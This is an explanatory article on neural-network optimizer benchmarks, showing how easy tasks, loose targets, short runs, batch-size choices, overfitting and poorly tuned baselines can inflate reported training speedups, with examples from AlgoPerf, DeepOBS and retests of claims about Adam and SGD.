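# Optimizer benchmarks that are too easy: when a reported training speedup reflects the test tasks and not general ability

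## What does an optimizer benchmark measure, and when is a task too easy?

An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a neural network's weights during training. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine what the network computes, and training changes them gradually until the network does its task well. Training a large network takes a lot of computing time, so researchers keep proposing new optimizers to shorten it. To test one, they train the same network with the new optimizer and with an established one, the baseline. They then report a speedup, which is the baseline's training time divided by the new optimizer's. A speedup of 1.4× means that the baseline takes 1.4 times as long.

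An optimizer benchmark is a set of training tasks used to compare optimizers, with rules for running and scoring them. Each task, or workload, consists of a dataset, a model, a loss function and a metric, and some benchmarks also set a target score. The choice of tasks matters a good deal. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists optimizers with claimed speedups of 1.4× to 2× over AdamW, the usual choice for language models, and notes that developers of large models had hardly adopted any of them. Part of the reason may be that the speedups came from tests that were too easy.

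### What happens in a training run

At each step of a training run, the network processes a small random batch of examples, and the loss function turns its errors into a single number, the loss. The computer then calculates the gradient, which gives for each weight how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. The simplest optimizer moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

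w ← w − η · g

Here w is the weight, g is its gradient, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Training is slow if the learning rate is too small, and the loss jumps about or grows without limit if it is too large.

The learning rate usually follows a schedule. In a common version, it rises linearly from zero during a "warmup" phase, then falls along half a cosine wave to zero at the last planned step. The best results tend to come late, when the learning rate is already low. The planned length therefore affects the whole run, because a longer plan stretches the schedule and delays the decline in the learning rate.

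The training loss measures how well the network fits the examples it trains on. Users care about new examples, so researchers hold some data back and measure the validation error on it, with a further held-back portion, the test set, for a final check. The quantity measured often differs too. An image classifier is trained to reduce a smooth loss, but its users care how many pictures it mislabels. An optimizer can therefore do better than another on training loss but worse on error. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) trained a Wide ResNet, an image classifier, on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. AdamW reached a lower training loss than an older momentum method but a higher test error, 4.1% against 3.8%.

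Settings such as the learning rate and the length of the warmup are called hyperparameters. People normally choose them by trying several combinations and keeping the best, which is called tuning. The ranges they try form the search space, and the number of tries is the tuning budget. Both affect the result. When Dahl and colleagues simulated tuning AdamW with 20 tries, a narrow search space gave better scores than a broad one on all eight of their tasks, although the broad space contained the narrow one. A benchmark therefore compares whole training algorithms, which include the optimizer, its schedule, its other settings and the tuning procedure.

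### The main optimizers

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum updates the model using a running average of recent gradients instead of only the latest one, which smooths out the noise from random batches. Nesterov momentum is a variant that computes the gradient at a point slightly ahead in the direction the model's parameters are already moving.

AdamW adds a second running average, of the squared gradients, and divides each weight's move by its square root. Weights with habitually large gradients therefore do not take outsized steps. In symbols,

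w ← w − η · m / (√v + ε) − η · λ · w

where m is the average gradient, v the average squared gradient and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The last term, weight decay, shrinks every weight a little at each step. NAdamW is AdamW with Nesterov momentum; in practice, it gives the newest gradient some extra influence in m.

These methods scale each weight's move separately. Shampoo and Muon are matrix-based optimizers, which work on the gradient of a whole weight matrix, the grid of numbers that connects one layer to the next. Shampoo tracks how the gradients in the matrix's rows and columns vary together and uses these statistics to rescale the update. Muon replaces the momentum matrix with an approximation of the nearest matrix whose singular values (its strengths in different directions) all equal one, which keeps a few directions from dominating the update. It computes the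 approximation with a short series of matrix multiplications. It leaves some weights, such as the embeddings that represent words, to AdamW. PyTorch, a widely used software library for neural networks, now includes Muon.

### Why two training curves may have no single winner

The validation error curves of two training runs often cross, so plotting them against time may not show which run is better. Dahl and colleagues show two runs of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The runs finished with errors of 24.0% and 24.4%. Their curves crossed several times, even when the plot showed only the best error each run had reached so far. One run was ahead for much of the time, but the other overtook it near the end.

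Which of the two runs trained the network faster depends on the error at which training counts as finished. Both runs used AdamW, with different batch sizes and warmup lengths, so the ambiguity does not come from unusual methods. Dahl and colleagues report that such pairs are easy to find among the best dozen runs in almost any of their larger tuning studies.

Benchmarks usually compare optimizers in one of two ways. A fixed-budget comparison gives each method the same amount of training and compares their best scores. A time-to-target comparison sets a validation score in advance and measures how long each method takes to first reach it. This second kind of comparison also needs a runtime limit, after which a run that hasn't reached the target counts as a failure.

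A fixed-budget comparison gives a difference in loss, and it isn't obvious how much training time a slightly lower loss saves. To calculate a speedup, Wen and colleagues fit a curve to the losses AdamW reaches with different amounts of data, use it to estimate how much data AdamW would need to match the new optimizer's loss, and divide that by the amount the new optimizer used. They compare runs only at their planned end, because the loss curves of different optimizers can cross several times while the learning rate falls.

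A baseline tuned for the lowest error in a fixed number of steps was not tuned to finish early, so it is unfair to measure a speedup by how much sooner a new method reaches the same error. Dahl and colleagues tuned AdamW on ResNet-50 for the best error within 233,333 steps, then again within 186,666. The median errors over 20 repeats were 22.6% and 22.7%, a difference smaller than the usual variation between repeats. If the longer run were a published baseline, someone could report a speedup of about 1.25× by retuning AdamW for the shorter run, without changing the optimizer.

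### Steps and seconds

Time can mean either the number of training steps or the seconds that pass on a given machine (wall-clock time). A method that does more calculation per step may need fewer steps and still finish later.

SAM is a clear example of how an optimizer's score can depend on whether training is measured in steps or wall-clock time. It normally calculates two gradients per step to steer towards flatter regions of the loss. Dahl and colleagues ran it on the eight tasks of AlgoPerf, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.73 by steps but 0.12 by wall-clock time. Its learning rate schedules were set for the step count, so a version tuned for wall-clock time might have done somewhat better, but the gap was large.

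How much time Muon saves by taking fewer steps depends on the software and the model. Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Muon*, claim over 30% better sample efficiency with less than 3% extra wall-clock time. Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, tested a less optimized version of Muon on a newer edition of AlgoPerf. On the language modelling task, it reached the target in 40,724 steps, against 47,039 for a NAdamW baseline. But each step took 16% longer, so both methods used 43% of the time allowed. On an ad-click prediction task, Muon's steps took almost twice as long as the baseline's.

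Step counts are still useful because they measure how good each update is without penalising a method for unpolished code. But someone who pays for computers by the hour needs the wall-clock figure. In *DeepOBS*, an earlier benchmark suite, Schneider, Balles and Hennig (2019) suggest a compromise, which is to multiply the number of steps by the time a step takes relative to a step of plain SGD.

### Five ways for a task to be too easy

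People call a task "too easy" for at least five reasons: every tuned method reaches the best achievable score, the target is loose, the run is short, the model or dataset is small, or training is unusually stable.

A ceiling leaves little headroom, the gap between what ordinary tuned methods reach and the best possible result. In the DeepOBS results, SGD, SGD with momentum and Adam (the forerunner of AdamW) classified 92.3%, 92.1% and 92.3% of images correctly on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Final accuracy on this task will hardly separate good optimizers, although a tie among three methods does not prove that nothing could do better with that network. Speed might still separate them, since SGD with momentum took about one and a half times as long as the other two to reach the target accuracy.

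The speed score misses real differences in quality when the target is loose. DeepOBS also includes a network that learns to compress and redraw the same clothing pictures. All three optimizers reached its target in the same time, 1.0, the lowest value anywhere in the results. Yet their final losses were 23.8 for SGD, 23.1 for Adam and 59.2 for SGD with momentum, where lower is better. How much a target matters also varies by task. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made the AlgoPerf targets 10% easier, NAdamW needed only about 5% of its former time on the click-prediction task, but about 75% on language modelling.

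A short training run can favour optimizers that make quick early progress. Wen and colleagues trained language models on different multiples of the "Chinchilla" amount of text, which is about 20 tokens (word fragments) for each weight in the model. Muon did best at the Chinchilla amount, but two other matrix-based optimizers, SOAP and Kron, overtook it at eight times that amount. Developers sometimes train on more than 50 times the Chinchilla amount, so a test that stops at the Chinchilla amount is little help in choosing among the three.

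The most familiar complaint about benchmark tasks is that they are too small. Schneider and colleagues wrote in 2019 that many people believed CIFAR-10 and MNIST's handwritten digits were too simple to represent modern training, and they thought the belief had some basis. They still included small tasks in their suite for quick trials during development, and added larger ones for the actual evaluation. A small task is misleading mainly when someone treats its result as a measurement of large-scale training.

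It is harder to tell whether a task tests an optimizer's stability. Dahl and colleagues argue that popular tasks are a biased sample, because researchers keep using models that train without trouble, often ones designed while training with Adam. They made a small change to the Wide ResNet described earlier, so that the filters in its last block moved across the image one position at a time instead of two. The test error with Nesterov momentum rose from 3.8% to 7.3%, while AdamW's rose only from 4.1% to 4.2%, which reversed their ranking. A warmup of 1,000 steps brought Nesterov momentum back to 3.8%, so the weakness was easy to fix, but the standard version of the task had not revealed it.

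That altered network was still trained on CIFAR-10, so a small task can be unstable. A small task can also leave room for improvement. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more categories, the three DeepOBS optimizers ranged from 56% to 60% accuracy. Familiar tasks can be hard too. Researchers have trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet for years, but Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues (2025) report in *Accelerating Neural Network Training* that only one entry in the first AlgoPerf competition reliably reached the target on that task within the runtime budget.

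### An easy task is not the same as a weak baseline

A reported speedup can also be too large because the baseline was badly tuned and ran slower than the established method would with proper tuning. Wen and colleagues rightly treat this as a separate fault from a limited choice of tests, although a single paper can have both. A badly tuned baseline can occur on any task, including a very demanding one. The AdamW run planned for 233,333 steps would be an example if someone used it to measure speed.

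Tuning the old method as thoroughly as the new one, and for the same goal, fixes a weak baseline without changing the task. More tuning doesn't fix a task that is too easy. Depending on what made it easy, the task needs a stricter target, a longer run, or a model that is larger or harder to train. It makes sense to retune the baseline first, since this takes the least compute on the original task. If the speedup disappears, the baseline was weak. If it remains but then shrinks on a longer run or against a stricter target, the original task was too easy to support the claim.

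## How can an easy task make an optimizer look better than it is?

Even against a carefully retuned baseline, a speedup can come from the task. The simplest cause is stopping the comparison too early.

### Loose targets and short runs

Two hypothetical methods, A and B, both approach a loss of 2 without reaching it. After t steps, A's loss is 2 + 10t^(−0.5) and B's is 2 + 6t^(−0.4). B has the lower loss at first, but A overtakes it later.

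| Target loss | Steps for A | Steps for B | Speedup of B over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 15.6 | 1.60× |
| 3 | 100 | 88 | 1.13× |
| 2.5 | 400 | 499 | 0.80× |

If A is the baseline, B's inventor can report a large speedup, a small one or a slowdown, depending only on the target loss. For these curves, the speedup is about 1.13 × √d, where d is the target loss minus the floor of 2, so it falls as the target gets stricter. The ranking can also reverse when the optimizers are compared after a fixed number of steps. B has the lower loss after 50 steps (3.25 against 3.41), but A has the lower loss after 1,000 (2.32 against 2.38).

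Real training curves are less simple than these formulas, because each learning rate schedule is designed for a planned run length. The formulas give a fair comparison only if each value of t is the length of a separate run with its own schedule and tuning. Reading all three times off one long run would measure the effect of the schedule as well as the optimizer.

A short run can mislead even with a correct schedule. The two invented curves cross at about step 165, so B would win every correctly scheduled run shorter than that and lose every longer one. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) points out that short trial runs can mislead even when the small model has the same architecture as the large one. Loose targets have no standard correction because their effect varies greatly between tasks, as the relaxed AlgoPerf targets showed.

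### Luck near the ceiling

Two training runs with identical settings end with different scores because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Dahl and colleagues reran one tuned setting 20 times on each AlgoPerf task. On ResNet-50, validation error ranged from 22.48% to 22.75% and averaged 22.57%. On DeepSpeech, a speech recognition network, the error rate ranged from 11.3% to 17.1%.

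A spread of a quarter of a percentage point hardly matters if a new optimizer lowers the error by two points. But once every tuned method is close to the best achievable score, the real differences may be no larger than the spread. The test set also adds some noise. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the gap between AdamW and Nesterov momentum on the standard Wide ResNet is only about 30 images.

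Choosing the best result then produces a false gain. Suppose a researcher tries 20 variants of a new optimizer, all exactly as good as the baseline, runs each once and reports the best. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best will be 1.87 standard deviations better than the mean on average. With 5 variants the average gap is 1.16 standard deviations, and with 100 it is 2.51. Real scores don't follow a normal distribution exactly. In the ResNet-50 reruns, the best of the 20 was only about 1.2 standard deviations better than the mean, because the worst runs were further from the mean than the best ones.

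A small random difference in loss can also look like a large speedup, because the loss falls so slowly late in training. Method A from the earlier example needs 10,000 steps to reach a loss of 2.1. Suppose the loss at that step varies between repeats with a standard deviation of 0.005. The best of 20 identical variants would then have a loss of about 2.091, which A would normally need about 12,200 steps to reach. The researcher could report a speedup of 1.22× for a method that is no faster. At a loss of 4, the same random difference would look like a speedup of less than 1%. A lower target loss therefore needs more repeats, although it helps avoid favoring methods that are only faster early in training.

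Rerunning the winner with new random seeds removes this error, as does giving the baseline the same number of tries. A slower kind of selection is harder to remove. Dahl and colleagues imagine a researcher who tries 1,000 methods on a few tasks and finds one that seems to work "without much tuning". The search was a form of tuning, and new seeds on the same tasks won't reveal it, so the method has to work on tasks that weren't used in the search.

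### Gradient noise and batch size

Some optimizers precondition the gradient, which means they rescale it to account for the curvature of the loss, or how quickly the gradient changes as a weight moves. Without this, a long step can overshoot in a sharply curved direction, and a short step makes slow progress in a flat one. Adam preconditions roughly, one weight at a time. Shampoo does it for whole matrices, as does K-FAC, which estimates the curvature layer by layer. How much preconditioning helps depends partly on gradient noise, which tends to be lower on easy tasks.

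The noise comes from the batches. The gradient of a batch of b examples is an estimate of the true gradient over all the data, and its variance is 1/b of the variance for a single example. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, asked how large a batch can usefully be. They approximated the loss around the current weights by a quadratic function. A step with learning rate η along the batch gradient then gives an expected loss of

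L − η|G|² + ½η² (GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/b)

Here L is the current loss, G the true gradient, H the Hessian (the matrix of curvatures), and Σ the covariance of the single-example gradients; tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The second term is the progress the step makes. The third is the cost of overshooting, and part of that cost comes from noise and shrinks as the batch grows. With the best choice of η, the loss falls by

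ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + N/b), where N = tr(HΣ) / (GᵀHG)

N is the gradient noise scale. A batch of size N makes 50% of the progress per step that a perfect gradient would, a batch of size N/10 makes 9%, and a batch of size 10N makes 91%. Below N, doubling the batch size nearly doubles the progress per step, but far above N it mostly wastes computation. A simpler version, tr(Σ)/|G|², assumes equal curvature in every direction and takes almost no computation to measure.

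McCandlish and colleagues compared this simpler noise scale with a critical batch size, which they found by training networks at many batch sizes and tuning the learning rate for each. A run at the critical batch size needs twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples to reach a given score.

| Task | Critical batch size early in training | Critical batch size, average | Simple noise scale, average |
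|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits (images) | 20 | 200 | 900 |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs (images) | 300 | 900 | 2,000 |
| ImageNet, large photographs (images) | 1,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| Billion Word, English text (tokens) | 700 | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Dota 2, a video game, one against one (frames) | 50,000 | 3,000,000 | 300,000 |

The units differ, so only the image tasks can be compared directly. A batch of 1,000 images is five times the average critical batch size on MNIST but a fifteenth of it on ImageNet, so the same batch size gives fairly clean gradients on the easy task and noisy ones on the hard task. The critical batch size also grows during training, so a short run or a loose target covers mainly the early part, when gradients are cleanest.

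More recent measurements support the finding that the critical batch size grows during training, but not the simple formula for estimating it. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, took saved checkpoints of two language models, OLMo 1B and 7B, and continued training from each with different batch sizes. They looked for the largest batch that kept the loss within 0.01 of what smaller batches reached after two billion tokens. This size started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each. The simple noise scale was too low by several orders of magnitude, and for the 7B model it didn't follow the same trend. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) therefore treats the noise scale as a useful intuition, not an exact estimate. The noise scale explains why batch size matters, but it is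 a poor way to calculate the right batch size for a benchmark.

To see what noise does to different optimizers, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, used a noisy quadratic model. It replaces the network with a simple bowl-shaped loss and adds random noise to the gradient. Each direction in the bowl has its own curvature h and noise variance c, and plain SGD treats each direction independently. If the loss in one direction starts at ℓ₀, its expected value after t steps is

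(1 − ηh)^(2t) · ℓ₀ + [1 − (1 − ηh)^(2t)] · ηc / (2b(2 − ηh))

The first part is what remains of the starting error, and it shrinks faster when ηh is closer to 1. The second part rises towards the floor that noise sets on the loss. A larger learning rate raises this floor, and a larger batch lowers it.

In a direction with curvature 1, noise variance 1 and a starting loss of 1, training with batches of 100 examples brings the expected loss below 0.1 in 2 steps at a learning rate of 0.5, and in 11 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. With one example per batch, the lower rate takes 13 steps, while at the higher rate the expected loss levels off at 0.17 without reaching 0.1.

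Preconditioning involves the same trade-off. It lengthens the steps in flat directions, which speeds up the slowest part of training, but it also magnifies the noise there. Large batches keep the noise low enough for the faster progress to outweigh it. Under this model, better curvature information should therefore help most at large batch sizes.

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested the prediction on five network architectures, using MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a language modelling dataset. They tuned each optimizer separately at each batch size. K-FAC had the largest critical batch size in every case, and the advantage of preconditioning was clearest on the language model. Adam and K-FAC sometimes saved steps even at the smallest batch sizes, so noise reduces the benefit but does not always eliminate it.

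Batch size can change which optimizer comes first. Dang, Wen and Malladi (2026), in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size*, trained small language models on 1.7 billion tokens and retuned five optimizers at every batch size. SOAP had the lowest loss with batches of 128,000 to 1 million tokens, by up to 0.012. At 2 million tokens it was third, 0.021 behind Shampoo. Muon was slightly better than Shampoo at 512,000 tokens and slightly worse at 2 million. Some of these gaps are only a few thousandths, but the change in first place from SOAP to Shampoo also appeared with a different way of controlling the size of the weights.

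Dang and colleagues also proved that such a reversal can happen even with perfect tuning. They compared SGD with Newton's method, which divides the step in each direction by the curvature in that direction. For any large enough number of examples, there is a noisy quadratic with two directions on which the best-tuned SGD beats the best-tuned Newton's method with one example per batch, but loses to it when a single batch contains all the examples.

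Zhang, Islamov and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Explanation of the Adam-SGD Gap*, found a similar pattern in training loss on text, images, genomes and graphs. With a fixed number of examples, Adam overtook SGD as batch size increased. This happened at much larger batch sizes on images, which fits SGD's good record there. The exact batch size at which Adam overtakes SGD is less certain, because tuning Adam's two running averages separately improved its results at very small batch sizes.

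A test at a single batch size is weak evidence for a general speedup. An inventor who tries a preconditioned method on an easy task, with a batch well above the critical size, will see close to its full benefit, but a user whose batches are far below that size may see much less. A test with small batches can also understate the benefit for the many developers of large models who use very large batches.

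Testing an optimizer at a new batch size with its old settings isn't fair. Dang and colleagues tried more than 200 rules for adjusting Muon's settings as the batch grew. The best rule for language models kept the learning rates fixed and increased weight decay in proportion to the batch size, but the best rule for an image task raised the learning rates with the square root of the batch size.

### Overfitting on small datasets

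A network that sees the same few examples many times can start to memorise them. Lowering the training loss further then barely reduces the test error, or even raises it. Weight decay and other regularization techniques help by discouraging memorisation. Some optimizers also have a regularizing effect, for instance because their noise or step sizes lead to different solutions.

An optimizer can therefore achieve lower test error without being better at reducing the loss. This may partly explain the differences between optimizers on CIFAR-10. Zhang, Li and colleagues counted the steps a 32-layer image classifier needed to reach a target accuracy. The gaps between optimizers were much smaller for training accuracy than for validation accuracy. With an 8-layer network, the two measurements gave almost the same curves, so the effect doesn't depend on the dataset alone.

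Dahl and colleagues warn that this can easily make a comparison unfair. A researcher might choose tasks where overfitting is the main difficulty, then give too little regularization to a baseline that reduces the training loss faster than the new method. AdamW on the standard Wide ResNet was in roughly this position. If a new optimizer beat it there, the first thing to try would be regularizing AdamW more.

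A regularization gain is useful to someone with a small dataset, but it may not carry over to large language models, which often see less than one full pass of their training data. Researchers can separate regularization from faster optimization by also reporting the training loss, or by using enough data that no example repeats. Dang and colleagues did the latter in their image experiments by replacing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-5M, a much larger set of similar synthetic images, and training on it in a single pass.

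### Unusually stable networks

Popular tasks can also make an optimizer look better than it is by not exposing its weaknesses. Dahl and colleagues made small changes to three kinds of network to see whether the ranking of optimizers held. The first change, to the Wide ResNet, was the one that reversed the order of Nesterov momentum and AdamW. The second added extra batch normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside a network, to a 200-layer ResNet. The table gives the percentage of pictures each method misclassified. The fix is a learning rate warmup for the Wide ResNet and gradient clipping, a cap on the size of the gradient, for the ResNet-200.

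| Training algorithm | Wide ResNet, standard | Wide ResNet, altered | ResNet-200, standard | ResNet-200, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nesterov momentum | 3.76 | 7.26 | 20.90 | no successful run |
| AdamW | 4.07 | 4.20 | 26.26 | 27.22 |
| Nesterov momentum with fix | 3.80 | 3.78 | 20.91 | 20.94 |

Moving the Wide ResNet's last filters in smaller steps leaves a larger image at the end of the network, so the final layer takes in 51,840 numbers instead of 640. As a result, the largest curvature at the start of training rose from 32 to 1,052. On a quadratic loss, plain gradient descent becomes unstable when the learning rate exceeds 2 divided by the curvature, so this rise cuts the largest safe rate by a factor of about 33. Training with Nesterov momentum became unstable within the first 10 steps. It recovered almost at once, but the final error was nearly twice that of the original network.

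On the ResNet-200, the extra layers pushed the starting curvature above 10 billion. No learning rate in the search worked for Nesterov momentum, and warmup didn't fix this. Gradient clipping restored almost exactly the original error. On a 50-layer version of the network, the same extra layers had slightly improved both the error and the stability with Nesterov momentum, so a researcher who tested only that version would have concluded that the change helped.

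The third experiment used a Transformer, the standard type of language network, on a translation task. It compared two published designs that differ only in where they place layer normalization, another rescaling operation. Pre-LN puts it inside each block of the network, and the older Post-LN puts it between the blocks. Dahl and colleagues ran 100 random settings for each optimizer and design, and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Switching from Pre-LN to Post-LN lowered AdamW's best score from 31.3 to 30.8 and Shampoo's from 30.2 to 29.9, but it lowered Nesterov momentum's from 29.3 to 26.3.

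The order of the optimizers stayed the same here, but AdamW's lead over Nesterov momentum grew from 2.0 points to 4.5. The lead was much larger with less tuning. In simulated searches of 20 settings on the Post-LN design, AdamW's best score averaged 29.7 and Nesterov momentum's 20.0. Someone who tested only the Pre-LN design would underestimate how much harder Nesterov momentum is to tune than AdamW.

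These experiments show that the standard tasks hide a difference in how much help the methods need to train stably. They don't show that Nesterov momentum is a poor optimizer, since with clipping it beat AdamW by more than six points on the altered ResNet-200. A benchmark that scores complete training algorithms can allow for this difference, because a submission may include warmup and clipping from the start.

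The habit of reusing networks that train without trouble may also help explain Adam's reputation. *Understanding Adam and AdamW through Proximal Updates, Scale Freeness and Relaxed Smoothness* repeats a suggestion from a December 2020 blog post that Adam might be the best algorithm because people only keep using architectures it works on. This is hard to test directly, since few people publish networks that failed to train.

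Zhang, Islamov and colleagues provide indirect support for the idea. They found that individual design choices gradually shift the advantage between SGD and Adam. Replacing ReLU, which sets negative signals to zero, with the smoother GeLU shifted it towards Adam, and so did using layer normalization. Modern Transformers commonly use both layer normalization and smooth functions like GeLU. The result shows that an architecture can favour an optimizer, but not that researchers chose the architecture for that reason.

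New optimizers are usually at a disadvantage because they are tested on networks that people developed with Adam. But a new optimizer can have an advantage if it is developed together with the network. Kasimbeg and colleagues raise this concern about the modded-nanogpt challenge, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Entrants may change the model and the optimizer at the same time, so it is difficult to tell how much of a record is due to each. A fair test of the new optimizer would compare it with the old one, retuned on the new model.

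### Real improvements that an easy task conceals

The same mechanisms can make a good optimizer look worse than it is. If method A in the first example were the new one, it would appear 38% slower than B at a target loss of 4. Researchers who dropped it after that test would not discover that it is 25% faster than B to a loss of 2.5.

A task that every method can solve almost perfectly has a similar effect. Zhang, Islamov and colleagues found that the gap between Adam and SGD shrank when a large network made many passes over its data and could bring the training loss close to zero. In language model training with less than one pass over the data, the gap lasted throughout the run. For a model with about 50 million weights trained on a billion tokens, SGD's final loss was about 8% higher than Adam's.

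Batch size can hide improvements too, and no single size will show them all. In experiments by Zhang, Li and colleagues, SGD with momentum needed as many steps as plain SGD when the batches were small, and it did better only above plain SGD's critical batch size. The noisy quadratic model explains this result. At small batch sizes, momentum acts much like a higher learning rate, so it adds nothing once the learning rate has been tuned.

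Weight averaging showed the opposite pattern from momentum. It keeps a running average of the weights during training and uses that average for the final network, which smooths out some of the noise. This saved steps at small batch sizes on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but the benefit faded as batches grew because there was less noise to remove. A test with only small or only large batches would therefore have missed the value of one of the two methods.

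## Which older optimizer claims failed to hold up, and was the task to blame?

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers retested several well-known claims about optimizers, and most of the reported advantages shrank or disappeared. The main cause was usually that one of the optimizers being compared had been poorly tuned. Some of the tasks were also too small or too unusual to support a general claim.

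### How tuning alone can produce a gain

Tuning can produce an apparent gain even when both sides use the same optimizer. Dahl and colleagues showed this with the narrow and broad AdamW search spaces mentioned earlier. The narrow space covered learning rates from 0.0002 to 0.005 and weight decay from 0.02 to 0.5. The broad one covered learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.02 and weight decay from 0.000005 to 2, and it also varied the momentum setting. They ran 100 settings from each space on every task. To simulate a budget of 20 tries, they drew 20 of those results at random and kept the best, repeating this 1,000 times. The table gives the median for five of the eight tasks.

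| Task | Narrow space | Broad space |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, images (error) | 23.3% | 24.3% |
| Vision Transformer, images (error) | 22.0% | 23.6% |
| Conformer, speech (error) | 7.6% | 8.1% |
| DeepSpeech, speech (error) | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| Transformer, translation (BLEU, higher is better) | 31.4 | 31.0 |

Someone could call the first column a new optimizer and the second the baseline, and report that the new optimizer lowers the ResNet-50 error by 1.1 percentage points. Dahl and colleagues repeated two tuned AdamW runs 20 times each, changing only the random seed, and saw errors from 22.4% to 23.0%. The 1.1-point difference is nearly twice that spread.

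The broad space does worse because most of its settings are useless. Dahl and colleagues sampled settings on a logarithmic scale, and on that scale only about 10% of the broad space's combinations of learning rate and weight decay fall within both narrow ranges. A search with 20 tries would include about two of them. With unlimited tries, the broad space would do at least as well as the narrow one, because it contains it.

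Sivaprasad and colleagues showed in 2020 that the ranking of two optimizers can also depend on the tuning budget. Suppose optimizer A reaches an error of 5% with a tenth of its settings and 10% with the rest, while optimizer B reaches 6% with any setting. With five random tries, A finds a good setting 41% of the time, so B usually wins. With 20 tries, A wins 88% of the time. Sivaprasad and colleagues therefore want anyone who introduces an optimizer to publish one distribution of settings for all tasks, which others can sample at random.

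Leaving a baseline at fixed settings is even riskier. Dahl and colleagues looked for a single setting that worked on all eight AlgoPerf tasks, trying 100 settings for each of four optimizers. The best compromise, found with NAdamW, was still 17% worse on at least one task than the best setting for that task. With ordinary momentum SGD, the best compromise was 24% worse.

### Do adaptive methods generalize worse than SGD?

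Adaptive methods such as Adam scale the step for each weight by the size of its past gradients. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues argued in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017) that adaptive methods do worse than SGD on new data, even when they reach the same or lower training loss.

Part of the case against adaptive methods was an artificial classification problem. One feature of each example equals its label y, which is 1 or −1. Two more features always equal 1, and the rest are unique to that example. When most training examples are positive, Adam and two older adaptive methods, AdaGrad and RMSProp, give the first three features the same weight, τ. A new example's unique features never appeared in training, so they add nothing to its score, which is τ(y + 2). This is positive for either label, so the model classifies every new example as positive. SGD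 puts enough extra weight on the feature that equals the label to make no mistakes.

Wilson and colleagues also tested the optimizers on four real tasks: classifying CIFAR-10 photographs, predicting the next character in *War and Peace*, and two versions of sentence parsing. On CIFAR-10, the average test error over five runs was 7.65% for SGD and 9.60% for RMSProp, the best adaptive method. Other gaps were much smaller. On one parsing task, SGD's best score was 91.24 and Adam's was 91.11. They tried at least five learning rates for each method and two ways of lowering the rate during training, but left the remaining settings at their defaults.

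One of those settings was ε, the small constant in the denominator of Adam's update, m / (√v + ε). In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) pointed out that ε does more than prevent division by zero. If ε is much larger than √v, the denominator is nearly the same for every weight. Raising the learning rate in proportion to ε then makes Adam approximate SGD with momentum as closely as one likes, so with perfect tuning Adam can never do worse than SGD with momentum.

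Choi and colleagues reran the CIFAR-10 experiment with the original code to find out whether realistic tuning would close the gap between optimizers. With the original tuning, Adam and RMSProp again had higher test errors. When they also tuned momentum and ε by random search, the four optimizers they compared had nearly the same error. In their own version of the experiment, tuning the learning rate schedule was enough to close the gap.

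Incomplete tuning of the adaptive methods therefore explains the CIFAR-10 result. The task was also a poor basis for a general claim, because it left little room to show an advantage that was large on text. Choi and colleagues compared six optimizers on four further tasks and found little difference between the optimizers with a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10. But on a Transformer language model, Adam needed only 60% as many steps as momentum to reach the target, and only 25% as many as SGD to match SGD's final result.

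The retest doesn't prove that adaptive scaling helps on images. Choi and colleagues' best result with ResNet-50 on ImageNet, 77.1% accuracy, came from Adam with Nesterov momentum and an ε of 9,475. Such a large ε makes the scaling almost uniform, so the method was close to plain Nesterov momentum. They also used preliminary runs to choose each search space before running up to 100 trials in it. Someone who can do fewer tuning runs might still get better results with SGD on an image task.

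AdamW, a variant of Adam, later became the usual choice for language models, while SGD with momentum continued to do well on images. Some of Wilson and colleagues' advice has also held up. They found that tuning Adam's learning rate and its decay gave much better results than the defaults on every task, when many people thought Adam needed no tuning.

### DeepOBS and the comparison of fifteen optimizers

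Choi and colleagues also retested two results from DeepOBS, the 2019 benchmark suite. Schneider and colleagues built it because papers on new optimizers followed no common standard, apart from a fondness for MNIST. It has more than twenty test problems, ranging from noisy functions of two variables to large image classifiers on ImageNet. For routine use they recommend two sets of four:

| Small set | Large set |
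|---|---|
| An artificial quadratic loss with 100 variables | Compressing and redrawing Fashion-MNIST pictures |
| Compressing and redrawing MNIST digits | Classifying CIFAR-100 photographs |
| Classifying Fashion-MNIST pictures | Classifying photographs of house numbers |
| Classifying CIFAR-10 photographs | Predicting characters in *War and Peace* |

Schneider and colleagues kept MNIST and CIFAR-10 out of the large set, in keeping with their worry about both. But that set is still modest, and it leaves out ImageNet, which is too big for many users to download and train on.

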